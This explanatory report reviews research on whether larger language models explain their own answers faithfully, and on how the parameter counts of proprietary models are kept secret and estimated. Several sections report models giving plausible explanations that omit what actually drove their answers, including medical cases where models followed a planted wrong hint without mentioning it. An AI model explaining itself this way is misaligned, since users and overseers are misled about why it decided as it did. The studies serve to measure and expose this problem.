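A study of manageable size could fill the gap. Wang and colleagues tested five sizes of Llama to mark reports but not to write them. ProfBench has about 31 criteria per task, so if each of the five models wrote one report on each of the 40 tasks, specialists would have to give about 6,100 yes-or-no marks, fewer than the 7,347 they have already given. Five sizes would be enough to show whether expert marks keep rising with size or level off, though the researchers would have to give all five models the same post-training.

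## Do larger models explain their own answers more faithfully?

Very small models explain their own answers less faithfully than larger ones, but the advantage of size seems to fade once a model is moderately capable. Most of the evidence comes from tests on film reviews and common-sense questions. Expert marks don't measure faithfulness, because specialists can't see what produced the model's answer. T-FIX, for example, rewards a model for citing the considerations clinicians use, whether or not those considerations influenced its prediction.

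In one example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a long-term treatment for a patient in a medical licensing exam question. The patient, a 19-year-old woman, collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure. In hospital she is alert, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, and a doctor would probably accept these reasons as sensible. The researchers then removed one detail at a time and asked each version of the question 50 times. Her mental state on arrival affected the answers more than three times as much as either of the cited details, but none of the explanations mentioned it.

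Ordinary training doesn't check whether a model's explanation matches the calculation behind its answer, so the two can differ. Models learn to explain from explanations that people wrote, and post-training rewards the ones that readers like.

### Changing the input and checking the answer

A counterfactual test changes the input and checks whether the model's answer changes in the way its explanation implies. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used a three-stage version adapted from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024):

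1. The model classifies a film review. It calls "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative.
2. The researchers ask it to change as few words as possible so that it would call the review positive. It writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising."
3. The same model classifies the edited review in a separate prompt. If it now answers "positive", the edit counts as faithful.

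The flip rate is the share of edits that change the model's prediction. In another version of the test, the model first lists the words behind its prediction (here "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage") and may then change only those. For our 72-year-old patient, a model's explanation might be that it would have predicted low risk if her lactate had been 1.0 and her heart rate 80. The tester would enter those readings and check whether the model then predicts low risk.

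If a model has to change a case a great deal to change its own prediction, the result is weak evidence that it can explain that prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how a patient would have to differ for them to change their prediction about heart disease. OpenAI's o3 always found a change that worked, but in about a third of cases it chose the most extreme patient possible. A doctor learns nothing from hearing that a patient with ideal readings would be at low risk. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, o3's edits changed its prediction only about 40% of the time. Models with greater general capability were not clearly better at this.

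### Flip rates from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters

Kalyvas and colleagues did ask for minimal edits. They tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen2.5 models on classifying film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The flip rates below are averages over three prompts.

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 4% | 20% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 46% | 23% |
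| Llama, 8 billion | 90% | 63% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 87% | 94% |

The rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. This measures how consistently larger models score higher, not by how much. After adjusting for task, model family and prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues found that each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

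A gain of 12 points per doubling in size can't continue for long, because a flip rate that started at 40% would reach 100% after five doublings. Most of the gain came from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The largest Qwen model has about ten times as many parameters as the 7-billion one, but its flip rate was only 14 points higher on film reviews and 9 points higher on sentence pairs. At 12 points per doubling, it would have been about 40 points higher. Llama's flip rate on film reviews did not rise between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

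The team also fitted a curve that can't exceed 100%. On this curve, each doubling in model size doubles the odds of a flip, so 50% becomes 67%, then 80%, then 89%. Even this curve is too high for the largest model. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's 74% on film reviews, it predicts about 97%, but the measured figure was 87%.

The lowest rates may have little to do with how well the models explain their answers. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model altered about half the text of the reviews but changed its verdict on only 3% of them. A model that gives almost every review the same label would rarely change its verdict, however good its edits were.

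Larger models also made edits that matched human judgement more closely. People had marked the words they considered evidence for each answer. Between 26% and 34% of the smallest models' edits fell on those words, compared with 50% to 59% for the largest models.

However, a closer match to human evidence doesn't guarantee faithfulness. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to list its key words before editing a film review, the share of its edits that fell on words people had marked rose from 43% to 60%, but its flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. Across all the models, this prompt usually gave the closest match to human evidence but didn't consistently raise the flip rate. If a hospital made a model list its key findings first, its doctors might like the explanations better but learn less about the model from them.

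### Faithfulness and length

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the inserted word. In one example, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model is asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5 72B initially assigned almost all the probability to the answer that the text didn't settle the question. When "the building" became "the greyish building", it assigned 94% to the answer that the man was outdoors. Its new explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

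A model could score well on a simple version of this test by repeating the whole question in its explanation, which would then mention every word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore compared how often explanations mentioned words that had changed the answer with how often they mentioned words that hadn't.

That comparison is usually made with a correlation, which made concise explanations look more faithful than comprehensive ones. This was partly an artefact. Few of the inserted words changed a model's answer (on one task, only 1.4% did for Qwen2.5 72B), so the correlation heavily penalised long explanations for mentioning irrelevant words. To address this, the team gave each model five different instructions about length and combined the results into one score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that the explanations carry no information about which words mattered.

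The full study covered 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. This is better evidence than a flip rate in one respect, since the model can't choose an easy edit. But all three tasks tested common sense or simple inference. Siegel and colleagues point out that on such tasks, an accurate model's explanation can probably be convincing and faithful without conflict.

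### Older results

In 2023 the evidence seemed to show that larger models explained their answers less faithfully. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with and without the reasoning that the models write before answering. They used Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight multiple-choice tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. They concluded that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks, because it had less influence on the answer.

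The likely cause is that the larger model had less need to reason before answering. On the easiest task, a set of school science questions, it got 96% right without any reasoning, so reasoning could hardly change its answers. Lanham and colleagues accept that such reasoning can still be faithful. A doctor, for example, may recognise sepsis at a glance and afterwards give her real reasons.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and found a similar decline in faithfulness as Llama 2 grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They then corrected for the tendency of some weak models to pick the same answer letter whatever the question. After this correction, a model's accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in its unfaithfulness score. The measure may therefore reflect little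 more than how easy the questions are for the model.

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) studied much smaller models in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, using versions of DeBERTaV3 with 22 million to 304 million parameters. These models classify text but don't write explanations, so the researchers used LIME, a separate program that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour. The largest model was the most accurate on all three datasets. Its predictions also changed most when the researchers removed the words that LIME had ranked highest, which suggests that LIME's explanations were more faithful for it. However, the overlap between those words and the ones people had highlighted didn't increase with model size. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, it went from 0.28 to 0.26 on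 one of the two datasets compared and stayed at 0.23 on the other.

### Why the results differ

A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose the hospital's larger model predicts that the 72-year-old woman is at high risk. When asked to edit her record, it lowers her lactate and heart rate, then predicts low risk, so it passes the test that Kalyvas and colleagues used. But it would also have predicted high risk without writing any reasoning, so it looks unfaithful by Lanham and colleagues' measure. It also fails Siegel and colleagues' test if adding the word "urgently" to a nurse's note changes its prediction but its explanation doesn't mention the word.

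The LIME result differs from the 2026 result for other reasons. Both studies used the same collection of sentence pairs, but the models chose which words to edit in the 2026 study, while a separate program ranked the words in the LIME study. The smallest Llama model also has over three times as many parameters as the largest DeBERTa, so the models are hardly comparable.

### Patients' records and exam questions

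Kalyvas et al., Siegel et al. and Heyen et al. used no specialist tasks. Lanham et al. included MMLU, but its medical and legal questions were a small part of the whole.

The closest thing to a test of size in medicine is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Its seven datasets include patients with possible heart disease, diabetes and recurring breast cancer. A model predicts, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then guesses what the first would predict for a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of wrong guesses that the explanation corrects:

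score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the guesses from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Scores rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. The researchers also counted explanations that led all five guessing models to the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one. GPT-5.2's rate, 7.7%, was only slightly lower than GPT-5 nano's, 8.4%.

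These scores cover business and ethics as well as health, and every task was a choice between two answers based on a short description. They support the idea that size helps only up to a modest level of ability. They don't measure whether a 300-billion-parameter model would explain a full hospital record more faithfully than a 30-billion-parameter one.

Other researchers have used harder medical questions but didn't isolate the effect of model size. On 30 exam questions, Matton and colleagues found GPT-3.5 more faithful than the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the margins of error overlap widely and the models' sizes are unknown. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models of very different kinds on 150 questions. Only 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed from the question.

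A real reason can fail this test, so that figure is less damning than it sounds. If our patient's lactate, blood pressure and breathing rate all point to sepsis, deleting any one of them may leave the prediction unchanged even though the model used all three. This could also explain why cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), since easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer. The test is also noisy, since rewording the questions while keeping every clinical detail changed the six models' answers about 22% of the time on average.

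Hints give clearer evidence of unfaithfulness. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) added a line to each of 100 medical questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' almost never did. All three were leading models at the time, so general ability had not removed the problem.

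None of these studies had models write legal explanations, which are also difficult to test because they often rely on a statute or precedent that the model recalls from training. A tester can change the facts of a case but can't delete a statute from the model's memory. If a lawyer supplies the statute as a document, however, the tester can remove or alter it.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness in a separate experiment instead of adding it to an expert's marking sheet. The hospital could run one on past records from both models. Staff would change all the readings an explanation cites to healthy values and see how often the prediction changes. They would then restore the readings and alter something the explanation leaves out, such as whether anyone had ordered a lactate test. Finally, they would reword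 the record without changing any facts, to see how often wording alone changes the prediction.

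## Why are the sizes of proprietary models undisclosed, and how well can they be inferred?

The companies behind the best-known proprietary models keep the models' parameter counts secret, mostly for commercial reasons. Outsiders can estimate the sizes, but one of the most developed methods gives ranges whose upper end is about ten times the lower end. This limits what anyone can conclude about the effect of size from tests of these models, including seven of the 11 comparisons in ProfBench's report-writing results.

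### From published sizes to secrecy

Until about 2022, developers usually announced the size of a new model. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in 2020, DeepMind did the same for Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google reported in 2022 that PaLM had 540 billion parameters. These papers were partly about the effect of size, so they would have made little sense without the numbers.

OpenAI stopped disclosing the sizes of its models in March 2023. In its technical report on GPT-4, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. Two months later, Google published a report on PaLM 2 without parameter counts, disclosing only that the largest version was much smaller than the largest PaLM.

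Companies have a competitive reason to keep model sizes secret, because a rival that knew the number of parameters and training tokens could estimate the cost of training. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that size also largely determines the cost of running a model, so secrecy prevents customers from comparing that cost with the price.

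Safety is a weaker reason for withholding size alone. Nobody can build or misuse a model from its parameter count alone, although the figure might encourage rivals to train something larger. Details of the data and training method would help rivals much more. OpenAI and Google disclose the sizes of their open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, where secrecy would be pointless because anyone can count the parameters.

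### The 2025 transparency index

University researchers score AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, almost back to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. They also added companies that scored badly, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. But most of the companies scored in both years also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Some of these losses reflected real changes in practice. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Outsiders could have combined that figure with the number of training tokens to estimate how many parameters the model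 uses.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's web summary of the project, reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself. One of the four indicators in this group covers basic properties, including size, architecture and the kinds of input and output. A company must disclose all of them to get the point, so a zero alone doesn't prove that it withheld the size.

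Training data is even harder to determine than size. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, even though they release open-weight models. Anyone can count those models' parameters, but not the medical texts in their training data. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A high score on medical questions may therefore partly reflect questions that were in the training data.

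### Who receives the figure under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the parameter count in the technical documentation they keep for regulators (*Annex XI*, 2024). *Annex XII*, on the European Commission's website, also requires them to give the count to downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on the model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules apply to companies outside the EU if they offer a model there, even if only over the internet.

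Developers can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is voluntary. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the working group on its transparency chapter, which contains a form for the documentation. (Bommasani is also one of the researchers behind the transparency index.) The form specifies who gets which figure:

| Recipient | Parameter count received |
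|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | The total, to at least two significant figures, on request |
| National authorities | A range, on request through the AI Office |
| Downstream providers | A range |
| The public | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to publish it |

The highest range is "more than 1 trillion", so models with 1.2 trillion and 12 trillion parameters would have the same entry. A range also seems less precise than Annex XII requires, since the annex refers to the number of parameters. However, the European Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

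The public doesn't receive the figure because the Act treats the documentation as confidential. Anyone who obtains the documentation must protect the developer's trade secrets, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing it. A vendor that builds a sepsis tool on a proprietary model should know the model's size range but may not be free to tell the hospital. A hospital that built its own tool might count as a downstream provider and receive the range directly.

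### Leaks and Elon Musk's figures

In the best-known leak, the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has never confirmed this, though many people have since treated the figure as official.

Elon Musk has been more open about model size than most heads of AI companies. In November 2025 he said that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 shared a base model with 3 trillion parameters, and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. He was in a position to know, but he was also promoting Grok 5 and large numbers are good publicity. He didn't support the figures with technical documentation.

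In April 2026 Musk also gave sizes for Anthropic's Claude models. These figures are much weaker evidence, because Musk runs a competitor and Anthropic hasn't published its own. He may have heard them from someone who knew, since people move between AI companies, but an outsider can't tell whether he was guessing. He also has an interest in giving a large figure for Claude, because it makes Grok look efficient.

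### Working back from speed and price

Customers can observe how fast a model writes and what it costs. Epoch AI has used both to estimate size. To write a token, the computer chips have to read all the parameters in use from memory, so the speed of the memory limits the speed of the model:

tokens per second ≤ bytes read per second / (parameters in use × bytes per parameter)

Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model running on them writes 100 tokens a second and each parameter takes up one byte, the model can use at most about 270 billion parameters per token.

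That limit depends on several things the customer can't see:

- **Hardware.** With 16 chips instead of eight, the limit doubles to 540 billion.
- **Compression.** Storing each parameter in half a byte doubles the limit again.
- **Draft models.** Some providers have a small model guess the next few tokens and the large one check them all at once. The answer then appears faster than the formula allows, so the large model may be bigger than it seems.
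- **Batching.** Providers process many customers' requests together, which makes each answer cheaper but slower. In a mixture-of-experts model, the requests in a batch use different experts, so the chips may read most of the model at each step. The speed then depends partly on total parameters as well as active ones.

Price is a second clue because the cost of running a model rises with the number of parameters it uses. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, and competition should keep their prices fairly close to cost. An analyst can estimate a proprietary model's size by comparing its price with theirs, but the estimate depends on what profit margin the analyst assumes. If a developer charges $10 for a million tokens, the cost might be $5 or $2, and the estimated sizes would differ by a factor of 2.5.

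In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and cautioned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of two. If they are roughly right, both models had far fewer parameters than the leaked figure for GPT-4, even though they were newer and generally better.

### Lower bounds from famous books

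Nikolić looks for a figure that a model's size should exceed, rather than an estimate of the size itself. He gives a model a few words from a famous text, such as "be or not to be that is the", and asks for the next word. Nearly every large model has been trained on texts like *Hamlet*, probably many times, and larger models tend to reproduce them more accurately.

He used 37 popular texts, including the Bible, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and four obscure ones for comparison. From each text he took 100 random fragments at each of six lengths, from four to 24 words. He prompted the model with each fragment in five ways and counted the fragment as correct if any of the five answers was right. This required 123,000 prompts for each model.

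For every popular text and fragment length, he recorded the model's accuracy and how far it exceeded the average on the obscure texts. This gives 444 numbers per model. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then reduces them to the single score, z, that best separates the models. For 19 dense open-weight models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size in billions followed this curve:

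size = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

Nikolić predicted each model's size from the other 18, and every prediction was within a factor of two. He therefore takes half the predicted size as a lower bound.

He obtains a second bound by comparing models in pairs. If one model is more accurate than a model of known size on so many texts that chance is unlikely to explain it, he concludes that the first model is larger. About 91% of these conclusions were correct for the dense models. The final bound is the higher of the two bounds.

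Nikolić checked the method on 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size. All but one of the bounds were below the true total, some of them far below it. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion.

The exception is WizardLM-2, a Microsoft model. Nikolić counts its bound as valid because he lists the model at 176 billion parameters, eight experts times 22 billion. But the experts share some layers, so the true total is about 141 billion. The curve predicted 302 billion, and even half of that, 151 billion, exceeds the true total. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't perform better than a dense model with the same total, so a prediction that high shouldn't occur.

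He then tested 21 proprietary models. The bounds follow the order of each company's product range:

| Company | Larger model | Lower bound | Smaller model | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 405 billion | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 124 billion |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion |
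| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Max | 104 billion | Qwen3.6 Flash | 35 billion |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, but their actual sizes could differ greatly. Four of the open-weight models in Nikolić's own test had the same bound, and their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to a trillion. The bounds therefore don't support his suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped making its main models larger and improved them in other ways.

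These size estimates are too uncertain to show whether larger models bring diminishing returns on ProfBench. Before halving, the curve gives 7 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 nano, 21 billion for mini and 122 billion for the full model. If those figures were right, the threefold increase in size from nano to mini added 14.4 points on ProfBench's reports and the sixfold increase from mini to the full model added only 3.1, which would be strong evidence of diminishing returns. But for the 16 mixture-of-experts models, the same curve gave estimates ranging from a fifth of the true size to about double it, so the ratios between the three GPT-4.1 models could easily be wrong by more than the difference we would be trying to explain.

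### Is GPT-5.5 1.5, 4.7 or 9.7 trillion?

In Li's knowledge test, recall of obscure facts rose steadily with size in open-weight models, so the test can also be used to estimate the size of a proprietary model. The proprietary model answers the same questions, and the line fitted to the open-weight models converts its score into a size. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, this method gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the figure spread quickly on social media.

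Two other researchers reran Li's code and found two serious problems. The first was in the scoring. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the harder tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero.

Suppose a small model answers 10 of 100 hard questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 90, while a large one answers 50 correctly and declines the rest. Their scores are −80% and 50%, a gap of 130 points. If the code raises the small model's score to zero, the gap shrinks to 50 points. Across the open-weight models, this floor made recall appear to improve more slowly with size. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 points with the floor and about 28 without it. Because the floor makes the gain from each increase in size look smaller, it leads to larger size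 estimates for models with high scores.

The second problem was that the researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (about 9%) as ambiguous or wrong. Most asked about computer scientists who shared a name with another researcher. One had an outdated answer for the highest peak in Bangladesh, as newer surveys point to a different mountain.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The researchers presented this drop as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on choices about method, and didn't claim that the new figure was the true size. Their corrected line fitted the open-weight models less well than Li's, and its 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true size nine times out of ten, ran from 0.26 trillion to 8.3 trillion.

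In a reply to the reanalysis, Li agreed and explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before publication. Li also tried other combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of proprietary models.

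The revised paper drops 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers. Without the penalty, scores can't be negative, so the floor no longer matters. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. That interval runs from roughly the reanalysis's estimate to well above the original one.

Li chose no penalty because it is the simplest rule and leaves nothing to adjust, although a small penalty fits the open-weight models slightly better. The estimates below, in trillions of parameters, show how much this choice affects the results. In the rows with a penalty, negative tier scores are still raised to zero.

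| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Fit to open-weight models (R²) | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.934 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 appears to be four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7. With a one-point penalty they appear equal, and with a two-point penalty Opus appears slightly larger. GPT-4.1 almost always guesses when it lacks the answer, while Claude models usually decline to answer, so a penalty lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 and raises the one for Opus. The fit is so similar in every row that it gives little reason to prefer one scoring rule.

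The findings about open-weight models still hold after the dispute. Larger models recall more obscure facts, total parameters predict recall better than active ones, and models of a given size haven't improved noticeably over time. The revised line also estimates known sizes reasonably well. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two.

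The sizes of proprietary models are harder to estimate, partly because the largest may be bigger than any model used to fit the line. The open-weight models used for the fit include only two sizes of a trillion parameters or more, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion. Even within that range, the estimate can be far off. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the fit, it is about a tenth of the true size when the model answers without reasoning.

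### How refusals shrink an estimate

To convert a score into a size, Li turns the fitted line around:

N = 10^((A − b)/a)

N is the number of parameters in billions and A is the score as a fraction. In the revised paper, a is 0.159 and b is 0.242. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the calculation is:

(0.826 − 0.242)/0.159 = 3.67, and 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700 billion

If OpenAI had trained the same model to be more cautious, and it declined to answer 5% of the questions it would otherwise have got right, its score would fall to 77.6%. The estimate would halve to about 2,300 billion parameters, although the model's actual number of parameters would be unchanged.

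Something like this seems to have happened to Anthropic's Claude Opus models. These are Li's results for four successive versions answering without reasoning first:

| Model | Score | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that Opus shrank by more than four-fifths in two releases. Li attributes the lower estimates to the later versions declining far more questions, and treats those estimates as lower bounds. This explanation is plausible, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. A model may decline a question whether or not it could have answered correctly, and Anthropic could also have made the model smaller.

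The most extreme case is Claude Sonnet. Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. The formula's estimate falls from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. Nikolić's lower bound for Sonnet 4 is 405 billion, well above the top of Li's range for that score, which is about 160 billion. The bound is probably the better guide, because a model is less likely to decline to complete a line from *Hamlet* than to answer a question about an obscure researcher.

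### Comparing the methods

The table below lists the figures for models with at least two kinds of evidence. Li's estimates come from the revised paper, except those for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which come from applying the paper's formula to the published scores.

| Model | Statement, leak or estimate from speed and price | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
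| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (leak) | Not tested | 0.62 trillion (0.19 to 2.0) |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 trillion (Epoch AI) | 0.11 trillion | 0.39 trillion (0.12 to 1.2) |
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion (Musk) | Not tested | 2.1 trillion (0.64 to 6.6) |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion (Musk) | Not tested | 2.0 trillion (0.62 to 6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None used here | 0.43 trillion | 1.6 trillion (0.50 to 5.1), with reasoning |
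| Claude Sonnet 4 | None used here | 0.41 trillion | 0.05 trillion (0.02 to 0.16) |

Musk's figure of 3 trillion falls within both Grok intervals, but this is weak confirmation because any figure between about 0.65 trillion and 6.3 trillion would too. The results give slightly better support to his other claim, that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base model. Their scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points, as we would expect if the two models had stored much the same facts, but unrelated models can also have similar scores.

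Li has a better test of whether two models share a base, which is how often they give the same wrong answer to obscure questions. Models from different companies very rarely do, even when both are wrong. GPT-5 and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong, and their overall scores differed by only 1.2 points. Li concludes that they probably have the same parameters and that Pro gets more computation when it answers, which would mean that a more expensive model isn't always larger.

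Suppose Li's method gave one proprietary model an estimated size ten times that of another. Each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3.2. If the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to about 50. The first model would probably be larger, but by an uncertain amount, and a difference in how often the two models decline questions could reverse their estimated order.

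The hospital would do better to ask its vendor to state the total and active parameter counts in the contract. But a vendor that has built its product on another company's model may know only that the total is above a trillion.
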